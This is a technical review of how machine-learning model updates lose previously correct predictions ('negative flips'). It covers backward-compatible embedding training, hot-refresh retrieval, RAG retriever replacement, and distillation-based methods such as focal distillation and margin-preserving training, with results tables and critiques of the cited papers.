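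They also measured how compatible a new model is with the old one after ordinary retraining. For each of three tasks, they trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000. The tasks were to predict whether a convict will reoffend, whether a patient will die in hospital, and whether a borrower will fail to repay. The compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest score came from predicting hospital deaths with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier.

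The paper measures improvement by the area under the ROC curve, which rose from 0.68 to 0.77. This area reflects how well a model ranks patients by risk, not how often its yes-or-no predictions are right. If only 40% of the old model's correct predictions survived, the new model could be right more often overall only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time. Some of the lost correct predictions may therefore come from a drop in accuracy that the area under the curve doesn't measure.

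An update can also help most users and harm one. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises the accuracy of her skin-cancer software from 70% to 90% overall but lowers it to 60% on faces. She may stop trusting the software altogether, or not notice and go on trusting it. Martinez and colleagues tried giving each user a personal update that put more weight on that user's past cases. Using records of students answering exercises, they compared personal and general updates for ten students by a score that combines accuracy and compatibility. The personal update improved the score by about 300% for one student but was slightly worse than the general update for three. The method assumes that a user's future cases will resemble the past ones.

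### Programs that depend on a model's errors

Unlike a person, a fixed rule in a program cannot relearn when to trust a model. Srivastava and colleagues describe a finance department that reads receipts with a text-recognition model and checks the company names against a blacklist of known fakes, such as "G00gle llc." with zeros in place of the letter o. The blacklist works only if the model reads the zeros as zeros. If an updated model reads them as letters, it returns "Google llc." and the receipt passes the check.

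They simulated such an update with images of 62 characters (digits, capitals and small letters). The old network trained on 4,960 clean images. The new one trained on 24,800, but they swapped a quarter of the labels for easily confused characters, such as the letter o and the digit 0, as hurried labellers might do. Accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, and the new network kept 89% of the old one's correct answers. By the arithmetic in the first section, about 7% of all test characters were negative flips and about 20% were positive flips.

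Nearly half of the negative flips fell on three of the 62 characters: the digit 0, the lowercase l and the capital Z. Accuracy dropped from 89% to 10% on the digit 0 and from 79% to 21% on Z. Nobody had swapped any Z labels, so checking only the characters with known labelling problems would have missed the drop on Z.

Srivastava and colleagues then estimated how often the blacklist would miss a fake name, assuming one misread character is enough. The miss rate rose from 55% to 86% for "Nlke", and from 49% to 85% for "ZUP", a fake of the soft drink 7up. They calculated these rates from the accuracy on each character and did not test them on receipts. The old system was already poor, and would have missed "G00gle" 85% of the time. Still, the estimates clearly point to more missed fakes after the update, while the engineers who updated the recogniser would have seen only a 13-point gain.

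Tracking accuracy separately for each category would catch the loss on the digit 0, but it doesn't always help. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and deliberately mislabelled some of the training reviews that mentioned comedy. When they mislabelled between 40% and 47% of the comedy reviews, accuracy rose on both positive and negative reviews but fell on comedies. At 47%, comedies made up 59.5% of the negative flips, compared with 20% when the labels were clean. A developer who read through the negative flips would probably notice this without having to guess beforehand that genre mattered.

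Downstream components can also be models. According to *Fixes That Fail* (2021), a more accurate model can make the whole system worse because the models in it are entangled. Improving an upstream model changes the input to downstream models, which were not trained on the new kind of data. A downstream model may even have learned to correct the old model's typical mistakes, which is why Srivastava and colleagues count how many of the new model's errors are new.

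A loss of compatibility may not matter in practice. Test sets contain cases that rarely occur in use, and where little is at stake, it may be right to give up some of the old model's answers for higher accuracy.

### Why stored embeddings stop working

An image search system usually runs its model once on every image in its stored set, called the gallery, and keeps only the embeddings. When a user submits a query image, the system embeds it and returns the gallery images with the closest embeddings. Face recognition works the same way, with a gallery of known people.

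The numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning. Training only pushes images of the same person or object close together and images of different ones apart, and countless arrangements do this equally well. Two models trained separately end up with different arrangements, so the distance between a query embedding from the new model and a gallery embedding from the old one is meaningless. The usual remedy is backfilling, which means running the new model on the whole gallery and replacing every stored embedding before the switch. With billions of images, this can take weeks or months.

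*Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Shen, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) proposed backward-compatible training (BCT) to make backfilling unnecessary. Its strict definition of compatibility applies to every pair of images. If the two images show different people, the distance between the new embedding of one and the old embedding of the other must be at least as large as the distance between their old embeddings. If they show the same person, it must be no larger. Because checking every pair is impractical, the paper tests average performance instead, and counts the new model as compatible if new queries give better results than old queries when both search the old gallery.

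Penalising the new model for any difference between its embedding of an image and the old model's failed almost completely in the BCT experiments. The researchers suggest that this penalty may have restricted the new model too tightly. BCT uses the old model's classifier instead, in the following steps.

1. The old model has two parts, the network that produces the embedding and a final layer, the classifier, that turns it into one logit per person in the training data. The classifier holds a list of weights for each person, and a person's logit is high when the embedding points in the same direction as those weights. The weights thus mark where in the old space each person's photographs belong.
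2. The developer freezes the old classifier, so that its weights no longer change.
3. The new network trains with a new classifier of its own on the new data, as it would in ordinary training.
4. At the same time, the new embedding of each training image also goes through the frozen old classifier, and the new network incurs a second penalty if that classifier fails to recognise the person.
5. After training, the developer discards both classifiers and keeps the new embedding network.

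The total loss is

loss = L(new classifier, new embedding) + λ × L(old classifier, new embedding),

where L is the usual classification loss and λ sets the weight of the second term, which Shen and colleagues call the influence loss. The only way to make it small is to put each person's photographs where the old classifier expects them, which is also where the old embeddings of that person are. Within that limit the new network can arrange its embeddings as it likes.

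The old classifier has no weights for people who appear only in the new data. Shen and colleagues either fill in each new person's weights with the average of the old model's embeddings of that person, or train the new network to reproduce the old model's probabilities for the people the old classifier has weights for.

"Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning" tested backward-compatible training (BCT) on face recognition. The dataset had 1.7 million photographs of 59,000 celebrities. The old model was trained on photographs of half of these people, and the new model on photographs of all of them. The first result column below gives the share of matching pairs that the system recognises as the same person when it wrongly accepts one non-matching pair in 10,000. The second gives the share of searches that find the right person when 1% of searches for people outside the gallery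 return a false match.

| Query embeddings | Stored embeddings | Pairs recognised | Searches successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 77.86% | 59.34% |
| New, trained separately | Old | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New, penalised for distance from old | Old | 3.10% | 0.50% |
| New, BCT with averaged weights | Old | 80.59% | 70.70% |
| New, BCT with averaged weights | Recomputed | 85.58% | 74.40% |
| New, trained separately | Recomputed | 86.96% | 76.88% |

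With BCT, the operator gets 65% of the possible gain in search and 30% of the gain in recognising pairs without recomputing the gallery. But if the operator later recomputes it anyway, the BCT model scores 1.4 points lower than an unconstrained model on pairs and 2.5 points lower on searches.

BCT failed when the old and new models used very different losses, and when the new network ended in a function that removes negative numbers from the embedding. But it worked across three successive versions. The third model, trained to be compatible only with the second, could still search the first model's embeddings, though slightly less well than the second could.

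### What compatibility costs the new model, and who pays

How well BCT works depends on how much the old model had failed to learn. In *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021) trained an old model on 500 of ImageNet's categories and a new one on all 1,000, and checked how often the closest image in the gallery belonged to the same category as the query. The rate was 46.5% for the old model and 68.1% for a new model trained separately, with a recomputed gallery. A BCT model reached only 46.9% against the old gallery and 62.4% against a recomputed one, a loss of 5.7 points compared with separate training. With faces, the loss was 1.5 points. The ImageNet update is harder because the second 500 categories include all the dog breeds. An old model that never had to separate dog breeds may give them all about the same embedding,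 and no query model can then pick out the right one.

According to *Towards Universal Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2022), the early methods also depend heavily on the old training data or its categories, which a developer may no longer have. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) concludes that methods without backfilling clearly make the new embeddings less effective for telling things apart.

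In forward-compatible training, a method from Ramanujan and colleagues, the developer prepares the old model's embeddings for an unknown successor by storing a second embedding of each image, called side-information, beside the ordinary one. Their example is an old model that encodes only colour because its task is to tell red objects from blue ones. If its successor must also tell circles from squares, the old embeddings will not contain the shape, but the side-information may. They produce the side-information with a separate network, trained without labels so that it is not limited to what the old task required.

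When the new model is ready, a small third network is trained to convert each old embedding and its side-information into the embedding the new model would have produced. Converting the gallery this way takes far less computation than running the new model on every image. In the ImageNet test, new queries against the converted gallery reached 65.0%, or 61.8% without side-information, compared with 46.9% for BCT. The method did not reduce the new model's own accuracy, because it left that model's training unchanged.

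The drawback of forward-compatible training is that once the gallery is converted to the new model's space, any other model trained on the old embeddings, such as a classifier that sorts them into albums, has to be replaced. With BCT, that model could stay in use. Simple nearest-neighbour search still works after the conversion. Forward-compatible training also does nothing to preserve the old model's correct answers, since the new model trains without reference to the old one.

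### Searching a gallery that is half old and half new

Even backward-compatible training does not ensure that individual searches keep working, because Shen and colleagues' test compares only averages. An update can pass this test and still cause negative flips, which here are searches that used to succeed and now fail.

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Hot-Refresh Model Upgrades with Regression-Alleviating Compatible Training in Image Retrieval*, studied negative flips in a common situation, where an operator deploys a compatible new model at once and recomputes the gallery's embeddings in the background. They call this a hot refresh. In a cold refresh, the new model is deployed only after the whole gallery has been recomputed. During a hot refresh, the gallery contains both old and new embeddings. Accuracy should rise steadily as more of the old ones are replaced, but Zhang and colleagues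 found that it can fall at first.

A new query embedding is often more similar to new embeddings than to old ones, so a search can return the wrong image when a gallery contains both. Suppose someone searches for the Eiffel Tower in a gallery where the photograph of the tower still has its old embedding and a photograph of a radio mast already has its new one. The query may match the mast better than the tower, although it would have found the tower if both photographs had old embeddings or both had new ones.

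Zhang and colleagues changed the loss to prevent this. Ordinary compatible training, in the form they use, minimises

−log(P / (P + O)).

P grows with the similarity between the new and the old embedding of the same image, and O adds up the similarities between the new embedding and the old embeddings of other landmarks. Their version adds a term N for the similarities with the new embeddings of other landmarks:

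−log(P / (P + O + N)).

To reduce negative flips, the new model is trained to place an image closer to that image's old embedding than to any old or new embedding of a different landmark. The order in which the gallery is recomputed also changes. The new classifier processes each old embedding, and those it is least certain about are replaced first, because a poor embedding is more likely to rank below a wrong image.

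They trained on 1.6 million photographs of 81,313 landmarks and tested with a gallery of about 760,000. Their flip rate is a conditional NFR, counted only over queries whose top result in the old gallery was correct. With the changed loss, fewer queries flipped and accuracy dipped less during the refresh. When the old and new networks had the same design, average accuracy rose without dipping even under the ordinary loss, but that loss still caused significantly more negative flips than theirs. So even with usable stored embeddings and rising average accuracy, some searches that had worked began to fail.

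Zhang and colleagues titled the conference version of their paper *Hot-Refresh Model Upgrades with Regression-Free Compatible Training in Image Retrieval*, but they write that negative flips are still far from eliminated. They counted only the flips that occur during the refresh, not those that remain once the whole gallery has been re-embedded. The operator also has to keep the original images to recompute the embeddings, and privacy rules may forbid keeping them.

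### Negative flips after a complete replacement

Recomputing every stored embedding avoids mixing old and new ones, but negative flips remain. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) measured these flips in systems that find passages of text and give them to a language model to write an answer. The old retriever, which finds the passages, was BM25, a formula that scores a passage by how often it contains the query's words and gives more weight to rare words. The replacements were two embedding models, BGE-large and E5-large, and SPLADE, a neural network that gives weights to words. Each replacement indexed the full collection from scratch.

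A query counts as served if the top results include at least one passage that human assessors marked as relevant. Irankhah and Arif compared the retrievers on three collections of questions, looking at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 results. In all 45 comparisons, the new retriever served more queries than BM25 but also lost some that BM25 had served. When only the first result counted, the new retrievers lost between 8.6% and 37.5% of the queries BM25 had served. The table gives the results for BGE-large with ten passages. Its last two columns show a combined ranking, which merges the BM25 and BGE-large lists and keeps the best ten.

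| Collection | Served by BM25 | Served by BGE-large | Lost | Conditional NFR | Lost, combined | Net gain, alone → combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 1,600 | 2,777 | 97 | 6.1% | 23 | 1,177 → 873 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia, several passages needed) | 6,484 | 7,088 | 143 | 2.2% | 24 | 604 → 677 |
| FiQA (finance) | 306 | 462 | 28 | 9.2% | 6 | 156 → 137 |

The flip rate depends on what counts as success. Many HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one passage. When Irankhah and Arif required every relevant passage to be among the top ten, the three replacements failed on between 12.3% and 17.3% of the queries on which BM25 had succeeded, instead of about 2%. The rate may also sometimes be too high, because a new retriever can find a good passage that no assessor judged.

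Queries were least likely to be lost when BM25 had ranked a relevant passage first. On FiQA, BGE-large lost 3.6% of these queries, but 20% of those where BM25 had ranked the first relevant passage sixth to tenth. As in image classification, narrow successes were more likely to be lost, though the second group had only 60 queries.

The lost passages had a limited effect on the final answers. On HotpotQA, Irankhah and Arif gave the ten passages from each retriever to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, and compared its answers. Only 15% to 21% of the queries that a replacement had lost went from a right answer to a wrong one, because the model had answered most of the others wrongly with the BM25 passages too. One relevant passage out of several was probably not enough. But where the model had answered correctly with BM25, the replacement's passages led to a wrong answer in 76 of 79 cases,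 so a better model would have had more correct answers to lose.

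## Training the new model to keep the old model's correct answers

Since ordinary training takes no account of the old model's answers, a developer who wants to keep the correct ones can add a condition:

minimise the new model's loss on the training data,
subject to NFR ≤ C,

where C is the highest negative flip rate the developer will accept. Xie and colleagues start from the strictest version, C = 0, and then loosen it, because it would be hard to satisfy throughout training.

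### Turning a count of flips into a loss

Training cannot use the negative flip rate (NFR) directly. It adjusts each parameter by following the gradient, which gives the change in the loss when that parameter changes very slightly. Such a slight change usually leaves the number of flips the same. Suppose the old model labeled a photograph correctly, but the new model gives the correct label a probability of 40% and a wrong label 60%. A training step that moves these to 41% and 59% is progress, but the photograph is still a negative flip. The gradient of the count is therefore zero almost everywhere. Flips are also rare, so most training examples would contribute nothing to the count.

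Xie and colleagues replace the count with a distance between the two models' outputs, which changes smoothly. Their default is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities departs from another, which is zero when the two are identical. They also tried the distance between the vectors by which the two models represent a sentence internally. They then moved the condition into the loss with a standard technique, Lagrangian relaxation, which puts a price on breaking a condition instead of forbidding it:

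loss = classification loss + μ × (distance from the old model − C).

The weight on the penalty is μ. Since C is a constant, it doesn't affect the gradient, so the objective reduces to ordinary training plus distillation with the old model as the teacher. Training this way no longer enforces the cap. The developer has to choose μ and train the model before finding out its negative flip rate (NFR).

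In their experiments, Xie and colleagues applied the penalty only to examples on which the new model was making a negative flip at that point in training. On every other example, the new model's confidence could differ from the old model's without adding to the penalty.

Distillation lowered the average negative flip rate (NFR) over the seven GLUE tests from 4.31% to 2.99% when the new model was a retrained BERT-base, and from 4.57% to 2.91% when it was BERT-large. Average accuracy rose by 1.7 and 1.3 points respectively, but part of that gain may come from longer training, since the runs with distillation went through the data six to eight times and the others four to six.

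The averages also overstate the method's benefit, because they give a test with 300 examples the same weight as one with 40,000. For the update to BERT-large, the NFR fell most on the two smallest tests, from 12.27% to 5.42% on RTE and from 5.88% to 2.45% on the paraphrase test. On MNLI, a much larger test of whether one sentence follows from another, it fell only from 3.95% to 3.76%. For the retrained BERT-base, the NFR on MNLI rose from 3.56% to 4.32%.

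### Earlier penalties for departing from the old model

The idea of training a new model to stay close to its predecessor is older than the term "negative flip". In 2016, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues proposed it in *Launch and Iterate* as a way to reduce the labelling needed to test updates. When two versions disagree on an input, someone has to label it to find out which one is right. If an update from 90% to 91% accuracy only corrects errors, ten labelled disagreements are enough to show that the new version is better. If the two versions disagree as often as those accuracies allow, it takes almost 1,000.

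One method changes the labels the new classifier learns from. In a task with two labels, +1 and −1, the old model gives each training example a score between them. Where the old model was right, the new training label is a mixture of the true label and the old score. For example, if the true label is +1 and the old score is +0.6, an equal mixture gives +0.8. Where the old model was wrong, the new label is the true label scaled down, for example to +0.5. The new classifier therefore learns to stay near the old scores where they were right, and still learns the correct answer elsewhere, but less strongly.

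Cormier and colleagues tested this on three datasets with three kinds of classifier. Churn fell by 14% to 46% in all nine combinations, while the new model's accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. To see whether the effects accumulate, they also ran chains of 30 successive updates, each tied to the one before. Accuracy held up with equal mixtures, but in one experiment it dropped sharply when the old model's share of the label went above 80%.

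Bansal and colleagues penalised new errors directly. Their loss is

loss = L + λ × [old model right] × L,

where L is the ordinary loss on an example and the bracket is 1 if the old model got that example right and 0 if it did not. A mistake on an example that the old model got right therefore costs 1 + λ times as much as any other mistake. They varied λ on the three prediction tasks described earlier. At first, compatibility rose with little loss of performance, but pushing it higher led to a marked loss. A developer can therefore get some compatibility almost for free.

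Bansal and colleagues also tried two versions in which the new model imitates the old model's probabilities, either on all examples or only where the old model was right. Both did worse than the simple penalty on all three tasks. The researchers think this happened because the old model was less accurate than the new one and gave unreliable confidence estimates, which the new model learned to reproduce.

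### Focal distillation

Yan and colleagues began with the same penalty on new errors, setting λ to 1, and called it the naive baseline. When they retrained ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the penalty lowered the NFR from 6.44% to 5.72% and the error rate from 30.29% to 29.34%. But on the photographs of plant and animal species, it raised the NFR from 7.77% to 11.07% and the error rate from 41.06% to 45.47%. They found it hard to choose a λ that protects the old correct answers without making the network memorise those examples.

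The naive penalty also carries very little information from one model to the other, namely whether the old model was right on each example. Their main method, focal distillation, uses the old model's logits for every label:

loss = classification loss + [α + β × (1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0)] × D.

D is a distance between the new and old models' outputs. The base weight α applies to every training example, and the extra weight β only to those that the old model got right. With α = 1 and β = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary distillation. (The published formula has a minus sign in front of the distance, which would reward it, but this must be a slip.)

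Yan and colleagues use two versions of the distance D. In logit matching, D is half the sum of the squared differences between the new and old logits. In the KL form, they divide all logits by a temperature, convert them to probabilities, and take the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities. The KL form reduced flips only at a high temperature, such as 100, where it behaves much like logit matching. A likely reason is that a confident classifier gives most labels a probability close to zero, so at low temperatures even large differences between those labels' logits barely change the divergence.

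As an example of how the loss works on one input, suppose a classifier has to label a photograph of a cat as "cat", "dog" or "fox". The old model's logits for these labels are 3, 1 and 0, so it answers correctly. At some point in training, the new model's logits are 1, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 24%, 67% and 9%, so it answers "dog".

1. The classification loss is −log(0.24), or about 1.41. The naive penalty would double it to 2.82.
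2. The logits differ by 2, 1 and 0, so D = ½ × (4 + 1 + 0) = 2.5.
3. With α = 1 and β = 5, the weight on this photograph is 6, which makes the penalty 15 and the total loss about 16.4.

Nearly all of the loss comes from the distance, and the quickest way to reduce it is to raise the cat logit back towards 3 and lower the dog logit towards 1.

Suppose that the same logits belong to a photograph of a dog, so the old model was wrong and the new one is right. The classification loss is only 0.41, and with a weight of 1 the penalty is 2.5. The penalty still pulls the new logits towards the old wrong answer. If this were the only photograph, the total loss would be lowest with "cat" still ahead by about 0.7. With a weight of 1, the classification loss can close a gap of at most one logit, so the new model would correct the old one only where the wrong label had led by less than that. The limit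 isn't strict in a real network, because training on one photograph also affects the logits for others, but focal distillation can still prevent positive flips as well as negative ones.

This effect is clear in the results for the retrained ResNet-18. The old model's error rate is 30.24%, the distance function is logit matching, and the positive flip rates follow from the identity in the first section.

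| Training of the new model | New error | NFR | Positive flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Naive penalty | 29.34% | 5.72% | 6.62% |
| α = 0, β = 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% | 3.97% |
| α = 1, β = 0 (ordinary distillation) | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% |
| α = 1, β = 1 | 30.59% | 2.75% | 2.40% |
| α = 1, β = 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| α = 1, β = 10 | 30.44% | 2.39% | 2.19% |
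| α = 1, β = 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% | 3.63% |

With α = 1 and β = 5, the negative flip rate (NFR) is almost two thirds lower than without treatment, and the error rate is only 0.18 points higher. The KL form does nearly as well, with an NFR of 2.50% and an error rate of 30.63%. Yan and colleagues also tried backward-compatible training, which keeps the new model's embeddings comparable with the old model's, but it had almost no effect on the NFR, which was 6.39%.

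Imitating the old model only on the photographs it got right (α = 0, β = 1) lowers the NFR to 5.25%, which is a smaller reduction than ordinary distillation achieves. Ordinary distillation gives those photographs the same weight but also imitates the old model on the ones it got wrong, and it has a lower error rate as well. Yan and colleagues conclude that the new model has to learn the old model's behaviour from all the examples. The same parameters produce the logits for every photograph, and the old model's mistakes help to show where its boundaries between labels lie. A new model that matches only the correct answers can probably place those boundaries elsewhere, and so mislabel some test photographs that the old model got right.

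The paper gives no reason for the failure at β = 20. A likely cause is unstable training, since a squared distance with a weight of 21 leads to very large parameter changes at each step. Too much imitation can't be the cause, because a perfect copy of the old model would have an error rate of 30.24% and no flips. The new model moved away from the old one. Its error rate was 3.31 points higher, which accounts for at least that much of the 6.94% NFR, and positive flips also became more common. The jump between β = 10 and β = 20 is abrupt enough that the run is worth repeating, but it does mean that a developer has to tune β for each update.

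### What fewer flips cost in accuracy

Retraining the same network is the easiest case, because the old model is as good as the new one and imitating it sacrifices little accuracy. Yan and colleagues also applied focal distillation to the other ImageNet updates described earlier. The table gives their results for logit matching. The last column is the rise in the error rate divided by the fall in the NFR, which is the number of additional errors for each negative flip avoided.

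| Update | Error, untreated → treated | NFR, untreated → treated | Errors added per flip avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained again | 30.29% → 30.47% | 6.44% → 2.35% | 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 25.85% → 26.53% | 4.89% → 2.92% | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 22.86% → 23.83% | 4.03% → 2.56% | 0.7 |
| Same network, twice the images per category | 23.65% → 24.77% | 3.98% → 2.85% | 1.0 |
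| 500 categories to 1,000 | 23.65% → 25.11% | 8.05% → 7.37% | 2.1 |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, and twice the images | 23.81% → 27.90% | 3.56% → 2.44% | 3.7 |

(In the updates that change the data, the treated and untreated runs started from slightly different old models, with error rates up to 0.35 points apart.)

For the update to ResNet-50, focal distillation prevents 985 negative flips on the 50,000 test photographs, but it also prevents 1,325 positive flips, so the new model makes 340 more errors in total than it would without distillation. The KL form does slightly better, with an NFR of 2.90% and an error rate of 26.32%. Whether the extra errors are worthwhile depends on how much worse a new error is than an old one left uncorrected. New errors were far worse for the people in Bansal and colleagues' game, who had learned which answers to check. But in the last row of the table, the new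 model loses a third of its improvement over the old one to avoid about one negative flip per hundred photographs, which few developers would accept.

The naive penalty looks better here than Yan and colleagues' description suggests. In all three updates to a larger network, it lowered both the error rate and the NFR. For ResNet-50, it had an error rate of 24.41% and an NFR of 3.78%, while focal distillation's NFR was 0.86 points lower and its error rate 2.12 points higher. But the naive penalty raised the error rate when only the number of images changed, and it made everything worse on the species photographs. It therefore isn't a safe default either.

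The cost of imitation has a mathematical explanation. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, studied the problem of minimising a classifier's loss subject to a cap on churn, which they measured as the average distance between the old and new models' probabilities. They proved that the best solution is a weighted average:

new probabilities = w × true probabilities + (1 − w) × old probabilities.

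If the true probability of a label is 90%, the old model gives it 30%, and w is one half, the best new model under the cap gives it 60%. Distillation leads to the same solution if it mixes the training labels with the old model's probabilities in the same proportions, so a developer can tune the mixture instead of solving the harder problem with a cap. Jiang and colleagues prove an approximate version of this result for real networks with limited data.

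They also derive an upper limit on w. This limit rises as the cap loosens and falls as the old model's probabilities get further from the true ones. With a poor old model, a strict cap therefore forces the new model to keep more of its predecessor's errors. Because their cap applies to churn, it restricts positive flips as well as negative ones. The base weight α in focal distillation also restricts both.

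### Preserving margins when an update adds categories

Focal distillation reduced negative flips least when the number of categories doubled. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Simone Ricci and colleagues at the University of Florence attribute the flips in this case to shrinking margins, because adding categories reduces the correct label's lead over its nearest rival.

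Late in training, a classifier tends to arrange its categories so that the smallest gap between them is as large as possible. In a network that reduces each image to two numbers, the categories are arranged like slices of a pie. If five categories share the circle equally, each slice is 72 degrees wide, and an image in the middle of its slice is 36 degrees from the nearest boundary. With ten categories, the slices are 36 degrees wide and the distance is 18 degrees. Real networks use many more dimensions and have more room, but adding categories still pushes them closer together.

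Margin-preserving training adds a constant k to the logits of the new categories, but only in the classification loss during training. Suppose a photograph of a cat, an old category, has a logit of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", a new category. In ordinary training, the loss would be 0.13, and the network would learn little more from this photograph. With k = 4, the dog logit counts as 5 in the loss, which rises to 2.13. To bring the loss back down to 0.13, the network has to learn a cat logit that exceeds the dog logit by 6 instead of 2. The developer removes the constant after training, and the old categories keep the wider margins.

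Training with the offset k makes the network less accurate on the new categories. A photograph of a dog, a new category, has a low loss during training even if its raw dog logit is lower than the cat logit, because k makes up the difference. Once k is removed, the network may call the dog a cat. To reduce such errors, Ricci and colleagues train a second reference model on all the categories in the ordinary way. The final model then learns from the classification loss with k and from two focal distillation terms, one for the old model and one for the reference model.

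The table compares this method with an untreated update and with focal distillation from the old model alone, all with the KL form. In each case, the old model was trained on half of the categories. The test sets contain the same number of images per category, so the error rate on the new categories can be calculated from the published error rates on the old categories and on all categories.

| Update | NFR: untreated, focal distillation, margin-preserving | Error on old categories, untreated → margin-preserving | Error on new categories, untreated → margin-preserving |
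|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 14.04%, 11.94%, 9.26% | 40.4% → 34.3% | 37.8% → 42.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 12.20%, 10.22%, 8.62% | 37.3% → 33.0% | 35.4% → 39.1% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer, last layer only | 7.08%, 6.88%, 3.26% | 19.4% → 15.2% | 19.8% → 23.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 9.15%, 8.09%, 6.09% | 28.4% → 24.7% | 37.4% → 40.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 6.14%, 5.21%, 3.79% | 22.3% → 19.2% | 30.4% → 30.7% |

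Margin-preserving training has the lowest NFR in every row. Ricci and colleagues conclude that it doesn't simply sacrifice accuracy on the new categories, but only the last row supports this. There, the error rate on the old categories fell by three points and the rate on the new ones hardly changed. In the other four rows, the method mostly moves errors from the old categories to the new ones and leaves the overall error rate about the same. This can still be the right choice, because a mistake on a new category cannot be a negative flip, and nobody had come to rely on a correct answer there.

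Both parts of the method lower the NFR. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, it was 7.71% with the constant alone, 8.09% with focal distillation alone, and 6.09% with both. The 8.09% figure is identical to the one for distillation from the old model alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reference model would help by itself.

The developer has to train the additional reference model and find a suitable k. Ricci and colleagues used k = 4 on CIFAR-100 and k = 1.5 on ImageNet. If k is too small, the old margins shrink as before, and if it is too large, the network does not learn the new categories properly.

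### Inheriting the old model's faults

All of these distillation methods train the new model to imitate its predecessor, so they can also make it repeat the old model's mistakes. When Yan and colleagues retrained ResNet-18, focal distillation reduced positive flips from 6.39% to 2.12%, about as sharply as it reduced negative flips. In the update to ResNet-50, the new model lost more than a quarter of the corrections it would otherwise have made. Zhao and colleagues cite the same drawback as a reason to use an ensemble as the teacher instead of the old model.

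Jiang and colleagues argue that training the new model to imitate the old one only where the old one was right can make things worse. They compared ordinary distillation with a version of Cormier and colleagues' method that handles more than two labels. This version mixes the old model's probabilities into the training target only on examples where the old model's top answer matches the label, and uses the label alone elsewhere.

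The problem arises with ambiguous inputs. Suppose that for a certain kind of blurred image, 55% of the training labels are "cat" and 45% are "dog", and the old model gives exactly these probabilities, which is the best any model can do.

1. On the 55% of images with the label "cat", the old model's top answer matches, so the training target is its own probabilities, 55% cat and 45% dog.
2. On the 45% with the label "dog", it doesn't match, so the training target is 100% dog.
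3. On average, the target for "cat" is 0.55 × 55%, or about 30%, and the target for "dog" is about 70%.

Suppose 55% of the images of some ambiguous kind are labeled "cat" and 45% "dog", and the old model predicts those probabilities. If the new model were trained to match the old model's probabilities only on the examples the old model got right, and learned from the labels alone on the rest, it would switch its answer from "cat" to "dog" and be wrong more often than the old one. Distillation on all the examples would leave the probabilities at 55% and 45%. Some of the old model's apparent errors come only from which label an ambiguous example happened to receive, and the old model's probabilities can be more informative than that label.

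In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained the old network on 1,000 examples and the new one on those plus another 1,000. For each method, they chose the setting with the lowest churn among those at least as accurate as plain retraining, and they averaged the results over 100 runs. For a small image network on CIFAR-10, churn was 52.0% with plain retraining, 45.8% with the selective method and 29.1% with distillation on all examples.

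They also moved gradually from one method to the other, replacing the old model's probabilities with the true labels on more and more of the examples it had got wrong. As they did so, churn at equal accuracy rose steadily in both tasks they tried, detecting phishing and judging photographs of faces. Both tasks have only two labels, so at equal accuracy lower churn means fewer negative flips. In these tests, imitating the old model's mistakes helped keep its correct answers and did not lower the average accuracy.

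Distillation's success in Jiang and colleagues' experiments seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues, who found that imitating the old model did worse than a simple penalty. The quality of the old model probably explains most of the difference. Bansal and colleagues' new models had 25 times as much training data as the old ones, whereas Jiang and colleagues' had twice as much. When Jiang and colleagues cut the old model's data to 100 examples and added 1,000 for the new one, distillation had the lowest churn in 52% of their comparisons on tables of data, down from 84%. The drop was similar on images of handwritten characters, but distillation did better than before on photographs of celebrities. Yan and colleagues' ImageNet results also fit this explanation, since imitation did the most harm where the untreated new model had improved the most.

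The objection therefore matters little for routine retraining but a great deal for a major upgrade, and most when the developer is replacing the model to fix a particular fault. In that case, the base weight α pulls the new model towards the old model's answers on the inputs that the update is meant to correct, so the developer would do better to leave those examples out of the distillation term.

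### Inputs unlike the training data

The penalties in these methods apply to training examples, but users care about inputs the model has not seen. Jiang and colleagues expect imitation of the old model to carry over to new inputs better than accuracy does, because the old model's probabilities are less noisy than single labels. Their argument assumes that the new inputs come from the same source as the training data. The protection is incomplete even on the training data. For example, the ResNet-18 that Yan and colleagues trained with focal distillation had more negative flips on its training photographs than on held-out ones.

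The extra weight β has another weakness. It is meant to single out the examples that the old model could handle, but the old model usually trained on many of the same examples. If it fits them almost perfectly, as networks for small images often do, β applies to nearly all of them, and focal distillation becomes ordinary distillation with a larger weight. Testing the old model on examples it did not train on would measure its ability more accurately, but the developer would have fewer examples to use.

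Malware detection is a harder test because the inputs keep changing. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) examines detectors that developers update step by step without full access to the old data. After an update, up to 3–6% of malware went from detected to undetected. Adding positive-congruent training to the update roughly halved this in several settings and kept overall detection strong. The remaining cases are more dangerous than their share of all malware suggests, because attackers don't choose programs at random and may retry malware that the old detector caught after every update.

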